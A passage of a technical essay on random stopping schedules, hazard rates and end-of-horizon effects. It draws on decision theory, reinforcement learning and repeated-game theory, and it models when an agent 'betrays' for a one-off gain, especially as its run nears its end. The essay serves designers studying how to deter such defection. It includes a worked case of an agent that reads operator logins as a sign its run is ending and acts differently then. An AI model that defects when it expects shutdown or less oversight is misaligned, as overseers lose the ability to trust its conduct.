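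In these examples, end-of-horizon effects spread back no further than the time a plan takes, because no one else reacts to what the agent will do at the cap. When several players do react to one another, a cap can cause unravelling, in which the effects spread back further.

### Falling hazard rates

Like the machine buyer under the heavy-tailed schedule, an agent facing a falling hazard rate is short-sighted early and patient later in choices that it can make afresh at each step. Betrayal is different because the agent cannot undo it. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.2 at the first step and 0.01 from then on. Betraying now is worth 20v, while waiting one step and then betraying is worth v + 0.8 × 20v, or 17v, so the one-step comparison favors betraying now. But an agent that survives the first step can expect 100 more steps of income, so never betraying is worth v + 0.8 × 100v, or 81v. Even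 if the hazard rate at the first step were 0.8, never betraying would be worth 21v, which is still more than 20v.

How long the danger lasts also matters. With eight dangerous steps ahead at a hazard rate of 0.2, good conduct throughout is worth 20.9v and the agent refuses to betray. With nine, it is worth 17.8v and the agent betrays at once. If the agent couldn't betray until the second of those nine steps, it would refuse with eight dangerous steps left, even though the hazard rate is the same at both steps.

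When the hazard rate falls throughout a run, the terms in the sum for a delay start negative and turn positive. The best plan is then to betray immediately or never, since a moderate delay exposes the agent to the dangerous early steps and gives up the safer later ones. Under the heavy-tailed schedule with survival probability 1/t², the hazard rate doesn't drop below 0.05 until step 39, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would take any chance to betray up to step 38. Under the full calculation, it should refuse from step 20, when the hazard rate is still 0.093, because good conduct from there on is worth 20.5v. At step 19 good conduct is worth 19.5v, slightly less than betrayal.

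Political economists have applied the same reasoning to dictators. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, argues that an autocrat who expects a brief tenure gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the tax it would yield over that tenure. If the asset is worth G and yields v in tax each year, the condition is G > v/h. Olson tested the idea with Clague, Keefer and others in *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (1996). Using data for 1948–82, they estimated the chance of a coup attempt at 32% in an autocrat's first year, 20% in the second, and below 10% in most years after the sixth.

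An autocrat who faced a 32% risk every year could expect 3.1 years of tax, and would confiscate anything worth more than that. Suppose instead that the risk is 32% in the first year, 20% in the second and 10% in every later year. These figures treat every coup attempt as successful, which overstates the danger. A new autocrat can then expect 7.1 years of tax, and should spare an asset worth five years' tax even in the first year. A third-year autocrat would spare assets worth up to ten years' tax. Property should therefore become more secure the longer an autocrat is in power, but by less than the fall in yearly risk alone would suggest.

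Clague and colleagues find that property and contract rights are more secure under autocrats who have ruled for longer. One of their measures of this security is the share of a country's money that people keep in banks rather than in cash. The evidence fits the theory, but it isn't a clean test of a stopping distribution, because an autocrat can affect when he loses power. Clague and colleagues point out that an insecure ruler may confiscate assets to pay for soldiers and allies, and so stay in power longer. They argue that this would weaken the association they found.

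If the hazard rate falls but levels off, the end-of-horizon effects may die out. *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting* (Carmon and Shwartz, 2008) studies weights on later rewards that are sums of geometric curves, possibly infinitely many. It shows that with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy is stationary from a certain step onwards, and it gives an algorithm for finding that step. Power-law survival is outside this class, so the heavy-tailed schedule has no such guarantee, though the betrayal decision happens to stay the same from step 20 onwards.

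Carmon and Shwartz also construct a case in which the best choice never settles on one job. An agent repeatedly chooses between a job that pays 3 and takes two steps, and one that pays 4 and takes four steps, with payment at the start. The weights on later rewards shrink geometrically, except that every sixth weight is doubled. If the underlying factor is 0.5, these weights correspond to a hazard rate that cycles through 0.75, 0.5 four times, and 0. An agent that starts at a doubled weight should take the long job, then the short one, and keep alternating for as long as the run lasts, because the two jobs together take six steps and each long job therefore starts at a doubled weight.

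### Temptations of other sizes

The choice of G = 20v makes some schedules look better than they are. The next table shows the share of runs that contain a betrayal for five sizes of temptation, under schedules that all have a mean lifetime of about 50 steps. The triangular window comes from adding two random numbers from 1 to 50 and subtracting 1, so runs are most likely to end in the middle of the window.

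| Schedule | G = 5v | G = 20v | G = 40v | G = 60v | G = 120v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed end at step 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Uniform window, steps 1 to 100 | 4% | 19% | 39% | 59% | 100% |
| Triangular window, steps 1 to 99 | 1.4% | 30% | 66% | 79% | 92% |
| Geometric, h = 0.02 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Geometric, h = 0.02, capped at step 200 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 100% | 100% |

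Under the uniform window, the share of runs with a betrayal grows steadily with the temptation. Jitter makes the end effect rarer and moves it earlier in the window, and a larger temptation moves it earlier still. The geometric schedule is better than any window when the temptation G is below 50v, but above that threshold the agent betrays at the first step of every run. For a temptation of 60v, the uniform window would prevent 41% of the betrayals under the geometric schedule. Even the fixed deadline does better in one respect, since the agent behaves well for 49 steps before it betrays.

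The triangular window is worse than the uniform one for temptations of 20v to 60v. Fewer runs last into its final steps, but the hazard rate rises sooner because so many runs end in the middle. Clustering the endings around a target date therefore makes them easier to anticipate. With G = 20v, the agent betrays from step 62 under the triangular window and from step 82 under the uniform one.

A cap can also be combined with a higher constant hazard rate. If no run may last more than 100 steps and G = 20v, then under a geometric schedule with h = 0.04, betrayal occurs in the 1.8% of runs that reach the cap, compared with 19% of runs under the uniform window. However, the mean lifetime is about 25 steps instead of 50.5.

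Temptations may also vary within a run. Suppose h = 0.01 and the agent has a 1% chance at each step of being offered a betrayal worth 200v, with no other opportunity to betray. The agent takes the first such offer, so it betrays in about half of all runs. But an agent that has not yet betrayed is no more likely to do so at step 400 than at step 4.

*IID Prophet Inequality with Random Horizon* (Giambartolomei, Mallmann-Trenn and Saona, 2024) analyses a related problem in which a gambler sees a sequence of random values, may accept one, and gets nothing if the sequence ends first. With a geometric ending and bounded values, the best rule is to accept the first value above a fixed threshold. When the hazard rate changes, the best threshold usually changes too, and the paper's results show how much a gambler can lose by keeping it fixed. If the hazard rate rises, some fixed threshold guarantees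 at least half the expected reward of a prophet who knows every value and the ending in advance. A threshold that each value exceeds with probability 1/μ, where μ is the mean number of values, achieves this. For a broad class of endings that includes all falling hazard rates, no fixed fraction is guaranteed. For falling hazard rates alone, Giambartolomei and colleagues conjecture only that a fixed threshold cannot always guarantee half.

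Even with a constant hazard rate, an agent's choices can change as the stakes change. The burglar in *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* has the same chance of being caught at every burglary and loses everything if caught. If that chance is 5%, the burglar should retire once the loot is worth at least 19 average hauls. Before then, there is little enough to lose that another burglary is worth the risk. The burglar grows more cautious because the loot grows, although this looks like an end-of-horizon effect. A burglar who collected 19 average hauls on the first night should retire immediately.

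## Models of agents that do not know the ending rate

An agent that doesn't know the stopping distribution has to plan with its own estimate, so the hazard rates in its optimality equation are the ones it expects given what it has observed so far. Its expected hazard can therefore change at every step even when the true distribution is memoryless.

Suppose that a run has the same chance of ending at every step, but the agent doesn't know whether this chance is 0.02 or 0.2 and considers the two equally likely. Its expected hazard at the first step is 0.11. The run has an 82% chance of lasting ten steps at the lower rate and an 11% chance at the higher one. If the run lasts ten steps, the agent should therefore lower its probability for the higher rate from 50% to about 12%, which reduces its expected hazard to 0.041. If the agent can choose between 1 unit now and 1.08 units at the next step,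 it should take the 1 unit at the start of the run but wait after ten steps, although the true hazard rate has not changed.

### Why survival lowers the expected hazard

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, used this effect to explain why people in experiments discount later rewards as if the hazard rate fell with delay. The calculation is simplest in continuous time. Let λ be the constant but unknown hazard rate, and let the agent's initial belief about it be a Gamma distribution with parameters a and b. The density of this distribution is proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ), and its mean is a/b. At rate λ, the chance of surviving to time t is e^(−λt). By Bayes' rule, an agent that has survived to time t should hold a belief proportional to

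λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ) × e^(−λt) = λ^(a−1) e^(−(b+t)λ)

This is another Gamma distribution, with b + t in place of b, so the expected hazard is a/(b + t). Averaging e^(−λt) over the initial belief gives the survival curve that the agent expects at the start:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + t/b)^a

With a = 1 and k = 1/b, the curve is 1/(1 + kt), the hyperbola that psychologists often fit to the choices of people and animals. The table is for an agent with a = 2 and b = 20. The last column gives the smallest payment one time unit later that the agent values as much as 1 unit now.

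| Time survived | Expected hazard | Chance of surviving that long | Expected time left | Payment needed for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 100% | 20 | 1.10 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 25% | 40 | 1.05 |
| 80 | 0.02 | 4% | 100 | 1.02 |
| 180 | 0.01 | 1% | 200 | 1.01 |

An agent certain that the rate was 0.1 would expect 10 more time units at every point and always ask for about 1.11. The uncertain agent expects twice as long even at the start, because it can't rule out very low rates, which would make runs very long.

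The expected time left is (b + t)/(a − 1) if a is above 1, and infinite otherwise. When the agent plans over an endless future, a steady income would have infinite value if a were 1 or less, so Schultheis and colleagues require a to be above 1, which excludes the plain hyperbola (a = 1).

The expected hazard falls for every uncertain belief about a constant rate, whatever its shape. Differentiating the average of λ over the updated belief gives

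d/dt E[λ] = −Var(λ)

The expected hazard is therefore constant only if the variance is zero, meaning the agent is certain of the rate. *Strategically influencing an uncertain future* (2020) draws the corresponding conclusion for repeated games, where a player unsure of the continuation probability cannot value later payoffs with one fixed discount factor.

A little uncertainty about the ending rate has little practical effect, however. The expected hazard halves after b time units, and the agent estimates its chance of lasting that long at 1/2^a. With a = 20 and b = 200, the mean rate is still 0.1, but this estimated chance is about one in a million. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) note in *Why wait?*, a comparison of waiting decisions across biology, economics and machine learning, that ordinary exponential discounting returns as the uncertainty vanishes. The effect matters more if a confident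 agent is wrong. If the true rate is 0.005, the same agent has a 37% chance of lasting 200 time units.

Uncertainty can also offset a hazard that rises over time. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, considers people who become more likely to die as they age but don't know how frail they are. Each year survived is evidence of low frailty, and this can outweigh the effect of ageing. The two effects can also cancel exactly. Suppose the agent in the table faces a hazard of λe^(0.05t), which grows by about 5% per time unit. Its expected hazard is then 0.1 at all times, so it has an optimal stationary policy although its true hazard keeps rising.

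### Learning agents with a hidden hazard

In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) applied Sozou's argument to reinforcement learning. They pointed out that an agent with a single discount factor behaves as if it were certain of a constant hazard rate. In their model, each run has its own hidden hazard rate, which stays constant during the run. Their agent learns the value of each action under many discount factors at once and takes a weighted average. This works because a hyperbolic discount curve is a weighted average of exponential ones.

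One test of the method used a task with a single choice between paths. Path i takes i² steps and gives a reward of i at the end, and the hidden hazard is drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05. The chance of surviving n steps is 1/(1 + 0.05n), so path i is worth i/(1 + 0.05i²). Paths 4 and 5 tie for the best, at 2.22. An agent certain that the hazard was 0.05 would choose path 3. It would also value a reward of 10 after 100 steps at 0.07, whereas the correct value given the uncertain hazard is 1.67.

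Fedus and colleagues' agent estimated the values of the paths with a mean squared error of 0.002, against at least 0.566 for agents with a single discount factor. But an agent with a single discount factor of 0.975 could still pick the best path, and the new agent's accuracy depended on assuming the right distribution of hazards. When it assumed half the true mean hazard, its error was 0.814, higher than with the best single discount factor. When the hazards came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, its error was 0.235, only slightly below the 0.266 of an agent with a discount factor of 0.975.

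Fedus and colleagues also tried the method on 19 Atari games, where it beat a strong standard agent on 14. A control agent that learned the same set of values but acted on a single discount factor did nearly as well, so the improvement seems to have come from the extra learning rather than from hyperbolic discounting.

None of this tests whether an agent changes its behaviour as it survives, because the path task has only one decision and the method uses the same policy at every step. Schultheis and colleagues criticised this, and their optimality equation gives a policy that depends on elapsed time as well as the state. In one of their simulations, an agent can spend its income or invest it in an account that pays interest. It spends at first, then invests once its expected hazard has fallen far enough. In another, it collects a small nearby reward, stays there for a while because moving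 is costly, and eventually leaves for a larger reward further away. Neither change occurs with exponential discounting. The simulations illustrate the theory, but the agent is given the form of the hazard and doesn't have to learn it.

Later work has kept the dependence on time. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) studies how much an observer can infer about an agent's goals from its behaviour, and it allows for non-stationary policies for the same reason. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) replaced the static policy of Fedus and colleagues with one that uses elapsed time. Their agent learned faster and got more reward in a simple environment, and did better on Atari games. They also prove that, in endless runs, an agent can follow a time-dependent policy up to a planning horizon and then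 switch to a stationary one with a bounded loss.

### Changing behaviour without changing plans

An agent whose policy isn't stationary may still never want to revise its plan. Suppose an agent's expected survival curve is 1/(1 + t), and it can have 10 units at time 2 or 14 units at time 3. At the start, these are worth 10/3 and 14/4, or about 3.3 and 3.5, so it plans to wait for the 14. If it survives to time 2, its chance of reaching time 3 is 3/4, so the 14 units are worth 10.5 and it still prefers to wait. Its policy isn't stationary, because it would have made a different choice if offered 10 units immediately or 14 one time unit later at the start. Its chance of surviving the first time unit was only 1/2, so it would have taken the 10.

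Another agent restarts the same curve at every moment, as if it had learned nothing from surviving. It also plans at the start to wait for the 14 units, but at time 2 it values them at only 7 and takes the 10 instead. Unlike the previous agent, this one always takes 10 units now over 14 one time unit later and does not keep to its plan.

The table separates three properties. An agent discounts by delay if the weight it puts on a reward depends only on the time until that reward.

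| Agent | Has a stationary policy | Keeps to its plan | Discounts by delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that the hazard is constant at a given rate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Knows that the hazard is rising | Not in general | Yes | No |
| Learns about an unknown constant hazard | Not in general | Yes | No |
| Restarts a hyperbolic curve at every moment | Yes | Not in general | Yes |

Halevy proves that an agent using Bayes' rule to update its beliefs keeps to its plan if and only if its impatience, apart from any risk of ending, is exponential. This holds for any pattern of the hazard rate.

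Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955–56) is the classic account of broken plans. It considers a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and can reconsider the plan at any date. If the person discounts by delay, the original plan usually stops being the best one later, except in the "harmony case" of a constant discount rate. People who foresee the problem can restrict their later choices in advance, or make a plan that allows for their future disobedience. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an artificial agent that knows it is inconsistent also has a rational policy.

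Sozou's model doesn't explain these broken plans, as Dasgupta and Maskin (2005) point out in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*. In February, most people would rather do seven hours of tax paperwork on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but as 1 April approaches they are tempted to put it off. Someone learning about an unknown hazard should instead become more patient over time, and so more determined to do the work early. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest an explanation based on uncertainty about when a payoff will arrive. A blackbird may wait for blackberries instead of less nourishing raspberries that are due to ripen sooner, partly because either crop could ripen early. If time passes and neither does, early blackberries become less likely, and the bird may do better to switch to the raspberries.

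Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, measured the properties separately by asking students to choose between a payment and a larger one a week later, then asking again four or five weeks afterwards. More than half of the 176 students in the main analysis were time-consistent, but about a quarter of these did not have stationary preferences. Their willingness to wait depended on how far off both payments were, but they did not change their minds as the dates approached. About half of the inconsistent students did have stationary preferences. Halevy's possible causes include the implicit risk that a later payment will not arrive, which fits Sozou's model, and unpredictable changes in students' need for cash.

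### Announcing the rate

A designer can remove the uncertainty by telling the agent the hazard rate if the agent is certain that the announcement is true and will remain true. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) show that doubts about a promise act like an uncertain hazard and make the effective discount rate decline as the waiting time grows.

Other doubts can make the expected hazard rise sharply. Suppose the designer announces and uses a constant hazard rate of 0.02, and the agent can betray for 20v as in the previous section. An agent that believes the announcement never betrays, because it can always expect 50 more steps of income. Now suppose the agent assigns a 5% probability to a secret fixed deadline at step 200. A run with this deadline is sure to reach step 200, while a geometric run has only a 1.8% chance. If the agent gets that far, it should raise the probability of the deadline to about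 75%. It then expects only 13.5 more steps of income, so it betrays. This happens in 1.8% of runs, the same share as if the designer had capped the schedule at step 200. The agent would still betray at that step if its initial probability of a deadline were only 3%.

Experience of earlier runs can help even when an announcement doesn't. If the agent in the first table has seen 50 earlier runs end after a combined 500 time units, its belief at the start of the next run has a = 52 and b = 520. The expected hazard is still 0.1, but after 20 time units it falls only to 0.096, compared with 0.05 without those earlier runs. This assumes the agent is sure that every run has the same rate. If the designer draws a new rate for each run, as in the model of Fedus and colleagues, the agent remains uncertain about the current rate however many runs it has seen, and its expected hazard should fall as it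 survives.

Even an agent that is certain of the announced rate may have other information about when the run will end. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.02, and an operator logs in on 80% of final steps but only 5% of other steps. When the agent sees a login, the probability that the current step is the last is about 0.25, and otherwise it is about 0.004. Offered 1 unit now or 1.2 at the next step, the agent should wait on most steps but take the 1 unit when an operator logs in. Run lengths still follow a geometric distribution and the agent needs no clock, but its behaviour changes when the end is likely to be near. A designer who wants to prevent end-of-horizon effects must therefore also stop such leaks. People often misjudge a constant hazard even when they know the rate.

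## Game theory of random endings among several players

None of the agents so far faced anyone who reacted to the schedule. When two players both know how their dealings may end, each has to predict what the other will do near the end, and a remote ending can then change what they do in the first round. The standard model is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Rasmusen (2006), in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, uses these payoffs, shown for the player whose choice is on the left:

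| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 5 | −5 |
| Player defects | 10 | 0 |

Defecting earns 5 more than cooperating whatever the partner does. In a single round both players therefore defect and get 0, although both would get 5 by cooperating. Repetition can change this only if defecting now lowers the player's later payoffs.

### Unravelling from a known last round

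Suppose both players know the game will last exactly 20 rounds. In round 20 there is no future cooperation to lose, so both defect, whatever has happened before. In round 19 neither can influence what the other will do in round 20, so both defect there as well. The same reasoning, called *backward induction*, applies to every earlier round, so the players never cooperate and each gets 0 instead of 100.

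A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Rasmusen shows that every Nash equilibrium of this game leads to defection in all 20 rounds, even if the strategies include threats that no one would carry out. Always defecting is still not the best reply to every strategy, since a player who is certain that the partner will cooperate until the first defection should cooperate for 19 rounds and defect in the last.

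The induction therefore requires each player to be sure that the other is rational, sure that the other is sure of this, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out an even stronger requirement, that each player must still expect the other to defect next after a long series of rounds in which both have cooperated. In practice, people often cooperate in long games of known length until the last few rounds.

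### Why a wider window does not help

Let the game end at a random round, with every round from 1 to 100 equally likely, and let both players know this. If they reach round 100, they know it is the last, so both defect. In round 99 there is a one-half chance of another round, but both players would defect in that round anyway, so neither has anything to lose by defecting now. The induction continues back to round 1, as before. It requires only that no round can follow round 100, so it holds whatever the probability of reaching that round.

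Widening the window tenfold made betrayal ten times rarer for the single agent in the earlier calculations, but two fully rational players defect from round 1 however wide the window is. The single agent could wait because its income continued until it betrayed, whereas each player here expects the other to defect too.

A capped geometric schedule has the same weakness. With a hazard rate of 0.01 and a cap at round 1,000, the players will almost certainly never reach the cap, yet it still rules out cooperation in every round. Rasmusen stresses that adding a last round radically changes the results, no matter how far it lies beyond the expected length.

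The argument seems to prove too much, because almost any real relationship has some upper limit on the number of interactions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which traces the argument to Kavka (1983) and Carroll (1987), gives the example of a shopkeeper who can make at most one sale a second and will live for less than a thousand years. The shopkeeper and a customer can both work out that they will never make more than 10^12 transactions. The standard model assumes that they know the continuation probability after every transaction, which means they must also know exactly which transaction is the last possible one, but people usually know only that some limit exists.

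Players who ignore very small gains can also escape the induction. At round 1 of the capped game, a plan to defect only at the cap adds about 0.0002 to an expected total of about 500. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, show that such players can sustain cooperation in long finite games. But they also note that a gain can be trivial compared with the whole game and large compared with what is left of it. A player who reaches round 1,000 can gain 5 by defecting and has no future income to lose.

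### The threshold for a constant hazard rate

With a constant hazard rate and no cap, there is no last possible round from which to start the induction. Suppose that both players use the *grim strategy*, which is to cooperate until someone defects and then always defect. Let c be the payoff when both cooperate, b the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and d the payoff when both defect. A player can expect 1/h rounds, counting the present one, so continued cooperation is worth c/h. Defecting now earns b once and then d in each of the (1 − h)/h later rounds that the player can expect. Cooperation is at least as good if

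c/h ≥ b + d(1 − h)/h, or h ≤ (c − d)/(b − d)

With payoffs of 5, 10 and 0, the critical hazard h* is 0.5, so the players can cooperate if the continuation probability is at least one half. Rasmusen gets the same threshold for players who discount later payoffs instead of facing a random end. The threat of permanent defection is credible because, once each player expects the other to defect forever, neither can gain by cooperating alone.

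The threshold is the single agent's critical hazard for betrayal, v/G, with c − d as v and b − d as G.

Below the critical hazard, cooperation is possible but not certain. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium at every hazard rate, since each would lose 5 by cooperating alone. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986) proves more broadly that in endless games between two sufficiently patient players, any feasible payoffs can arise in equilibrium if each player gets at least as much as it could secure against a partner trying to minimize its payoff.

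Some of these equilibria depend on the round number. The players could agree to cooperate in odd rounds and defect in even ones, and to defect forever if anyone breaks the pattern. At a hazard rate of 0.1, keeping to the agreement in an odd round is worth about 26.3, compared with 10 for breaking it. When the hazard rate is constant and the partner's strategy doesn't depend on the round number, a player has a best reply that doesn't either, but players can still use round numbers to coordinate. They can even create their own deadline. If both expect cooperation to stop for good after round 50, neither has a reason to cooperate in round 50, and cooperation unravels back to the first round even though the hazard rate never changes.

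### Hazard rates that vary

Cooperation doesn't need a constant hazard rate. With the payoffs in the table, grim players can cooperate throughout if, in every round they can reach, they expect at least one further round. A hazard rate that alternates between 0.1 and 0.3 meets this condition. So does a rate of 0.1 that jumps to 0.8 for a single round, because the players still have a 20% chance of continuing, after which they expect ten rounds. Rasmusen allows the ending probability to vary as long as it never becomes too large, but the second example shows that cooperation can survive even a brief large value. *Reciprocal cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma repeated with random horizon* (1995) derives conditions for players who use *Tit-for-Tat* (cooperating first and then copying the partner's previous move), including when hazard rates steadily rise or fall.

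A falling hazard rate can delay cooperation without preventing it. Under the heavy-tailed schedule with survival probability 1/t², players in round 1 expect only 0.6 further rounds, too few to make cooperation worthwhile. In round 2 they expect 1.6, which is enough, so they can defect in round 1 and cooperate from round 2 onwards.

A rising hazard rate threatens cooperation more, because it can start the induction even when there is no last possible round. Benoît and Krishna give an example in which the hazard rate rises towards 0.5 but never reaches it. Mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection 0, and defecting against a cooperator x. If x is 4, the critical hazard is 0.5 and the players can cooperate. If x is 5, the critical hazard is 0.4, and the hazard rate eventually stays above that level. Both players defect from then on and, by backward induction, in every earlier round as well.

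This can happen even if the game is extremely unlikely to reach the dangerous rounds. If the hazard rate in round t is (1 − 0.999^t)/2, it stays below 0.4 for about 1,600 rounds. The game lasts fewer than 60 rounds on average, and its chance of reaching round 1,600 is below 1 in 10^200. Yet with x = 5, fully rational players defect from the start. Real players seem unlikely to reason this way, though the theory assumes they do.

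Carroll claimed that games of indefinite length have only uncooperative equilibria. In *Indefinitely repeated games*, Becker and Cudd (1990) showed that this claim depends on treating such games as finite games of uncertain length, and they proposed a model with continuation probabilities instead. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also saw that backward induction works without an upper limit on the game's length if those probabilities become and remain small enough. In *The effect of punishment duration of trigger strategies and quasifinite continuation probabilities*, Jones (1999) calls continuation probabilities *quasifinite* if permanent defection is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium in every prisoner's dilemma. An equilibrium is *subgame-perfect* if the strategies remain best replies to each other after any history of play.

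For games with finitely many actions, *Repeated Games with Probabilistic Horizon* (Arribas and Urbano, 2000) reduces the question of whether players can cooperate to the limit of a ratio far into the game. The ratio is the probability, as seen from the start, that the game ends in a given round, divided by the probability that it ends in the round before. Under a geometric schedule, the ratio is always 1 − h, where h is the fixed chance of stopping after each round. If the limit is zero, cooperation is impossible. This happens when a game's length follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of random events, even if its mean is 1,000 rounds.

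### Games in which a poor ending still leaves something to lose

The induction works in the prisoner's dilemma because a single round has only one equilibrium, so the players have nothing to threaten each other with in the last round. Suppose each player can also sabotage the other. If both do, each gets −6, and if only one does, each gets −10. Mutual sabotage is a second equilibrium because a player who stopped alone would get −10 instead of −6. In a game of exactly two rounds, the players can cooperate in round 1 by agreeing to defect in round 2 if both have cooperated and to sabotage each other otherwise. A player who defects in round 1 gains 5 in that round but loses 6 in round 2. Benoît and Krishna argue that this kind of threat near the end matters more than whether a game is finite or infinite.

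Games with a continuous range of actions can also avoid unravelling. *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons* (Bernheim and Dasgupta, 1995) studies games in which the continuation probability is always positive but falls towards zero. Cooperation in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma unravels under such a schedule, because defecting always gains at least a fixed amount while the value of future play shrinks towards zero. With continuous actions, however, players can reduce the gain from defecting by cooperating only a little.

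Suppose that each of two players chooses an effort x, which lowers the player's own payoff by x² and raises the partner's by x. In a single round neither makes any effort, though both would be better off if both made some. If they agree on an effort of 0.01, each can gain only 0.0001 by making no effort instead, so a very small chance of another round is enough to keep them to the agreement. At a constant continuation probability of δ, they can sustain any effort up to δ, so some cooperation is possible whenever δ is above zero.

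Now let the continuation probability be 1/10 after round 1, 1/100 after round 2, 1/1,000 after round 3, and so on. The players can still make efforts of 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, with an agreement to stop making efforts forever if either falls short. In round 1, a player who made no effort would save 0.0001. The future is worth 0.001 to each player if round 2 takes place, which has a probability of 1/10, so the expected loss is also 0.0001. The saving and the expected loss are equal in every later round too.

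Bernheim and Dasgupta's exact condition concerns the rate of decline. If δ_t is the chance of reaching round t from the round before, the decline is slow enough when

the sum over all t of 2^(−t) ln δ_t is greater than −∞

The powers of 2 arise because the temptation is proportional to the square of the effort. If the effort in round t is x, the next round's effort must be at least about x²/δ_t, so if δ_t declines too fast, any positive starting effort requires later efforts to grow without limit. A tenfold fall each round is still slow enough, but δ_t = e^(−2^t) falls too fast, because every term of the sum is then −1 and the sum diverges.

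According to Benoît and Krishna, if a game's one-round equilibrium is inefficient and some smoothness conditions hold, any cooperation requires the continuation probability to decline slowly. They also add a long phase before the decline in which this probability is high and constant. In the limit, as that phase gets longer and its continuation probability approaches 1, players can sustain anything the folk theorem allows. The players can threaten to withhold the small amounts of cooperation still possible during the decline, which prevents unravelling from reaching the earlier phase.

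### Doubts about the length or the other player

The horizon may also not be *common knowledge* among the players. A fact is common knowledge if both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on. Neyman's *Cooperation in repeated games* (1999) shows that cooperation is possible with a very small departure from common knowledge of the game's length. The players always know the length to within K rounds, and with probability 1 − ε they know it exactly. The number of levels of "I know that you know" is then ε times the length, and the length deviates from its mean by an exponentially small amount. An earlier version, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, sets K at 1 and proves that an equilibrium can come close to any outcome the folk theorem allows.

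These conditions describe an almost fixed deadline, which is nearly the opposite of a memoryless ending. In a game of 1,000 rounds with ε = 0.01, the knowledge goes ten levels deep. Backward induction needs another level for each round it moves back, so it stops long before round 1.

*Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) models two partners who each have a geometrically distributed exit time and know only their own. The game ends when the first one leaves. A partner who knows they must leave after the next round loses 5 by cooperating now, but gains 10 if the other partner is due to stay longer, because cooperation now will keep that partner cooperating in the next round. When the exit times are independent, the chance that the other partner is due to stay longer equals the game's continuation probability, so cooperation is worthwhile if that probability is at least one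 half. The threshold is the same for partners who don't know their own exit times. Each partner still defects in their own last round, but the other can't predict it, and cooperation doesn't unravel.

If the two exit times coincide with probability α, this simple strategy fails for the same payoffs once α reaches 1/3, because a partner about to leave thinks the other is too likely to be leaving as well. For almost every α below 1, however, Salmi constructs an equilibrium in which the partners cooperate for a long time and start to randomise as their exits approach. As the hazard rate goes to zero, their average payoffs approach those of full cooperation.

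Doubt about whether the other player is rational can have an even stronger effect. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982), both players know which round is last, but one thinks there is a small probability that the other can only play Tit-for-Tat. If the other player is in fact rational, defecting would reveal this, and both would defect from then on. The rational player therefore does better to imitate Tit-for-Tat until near the end, and the doubtful player does better to cooperate in return.

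Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the game. Some equilibria are worse for both players than another equilibrium. In all the others, nobody defects while more than

1 + (2a − 4b + 2ε)/ε

rounds remain. Here ε is the probability of a Tit-for-Tat player, a is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator and b is the payoff for cooperating with a defector, in units where mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection 0. The table at the start of this section gives a = 2 and b = −1. With a 10% doubt, the formula gives 83 rounds, so in a game of 1,000 rounds both players cooperate for at least the first 917. Kreps and colleagues say that the limit is loose and that defection may be confined to far fewer rounds.

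In a long enough game of this kind, permanent defection is no longer an equilibrium, whereas under a constant hazard rate it always is. But this result depends on what the players are uncertain about. If each thinks the other may like mutual cooperation for its own sake, they can cooperate until the last few rounds, but permanent defection is also an equilibrium. If only one player is uncertain in this way, permanent defection is the only equilibrium. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* shows that other small uncertainties can make almost any outcome of a long finite game an equilibrium, so uncertainty about the other player does not favour cooperation in general.

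Cooperation can therefore sometimes survive without a constant hazard rate, but behaviour then depends on the clock. Salmi's partners defect in their own last round, efforts shrink from round to round in the example with a falling continuation probability, and the rational players of Kreps and colleagues eventually stop imitating Tit-for-Tat. Only a constant hazard rate ensures that behaviour need not depend on the clock, whatever the decision problem.

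## Laboratory experiments with fixed, hidden and random endings

Two rational players who know which round of a prisoner's dilemma is the last should never cooperate, but people in laboratory experiments usually do. Selten and Stoecker (1986) had 35 people play 25 games of ten rounds each and told them the length in advance. Players typically cooperated until shortly before the end and then defected, so the end-of-horizon effect was clear but limited to the last rounds.

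Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015) summarise several such experiments in *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*. Over successive games, players cooperated more in the early rounds and less in the final ones, and they learned to expect cooperation to break down and to defect sooner. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2013) found the same in a meta-analysis that included new experiments. People therefore seem to learn a few steps of backward induction without following it to the first round.

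One possible reason players cooperate in a game with a known end is that they are unsure about the other player, as in the model of Kreps and colleagues. Andreoni and Miller (1993) tested this idea in such a game by telling players the probability that their partner was a computer playing Tit-for-Tat. Players cooperated more when this probability was higher.

### Random endings against fixed endings of the same expected length

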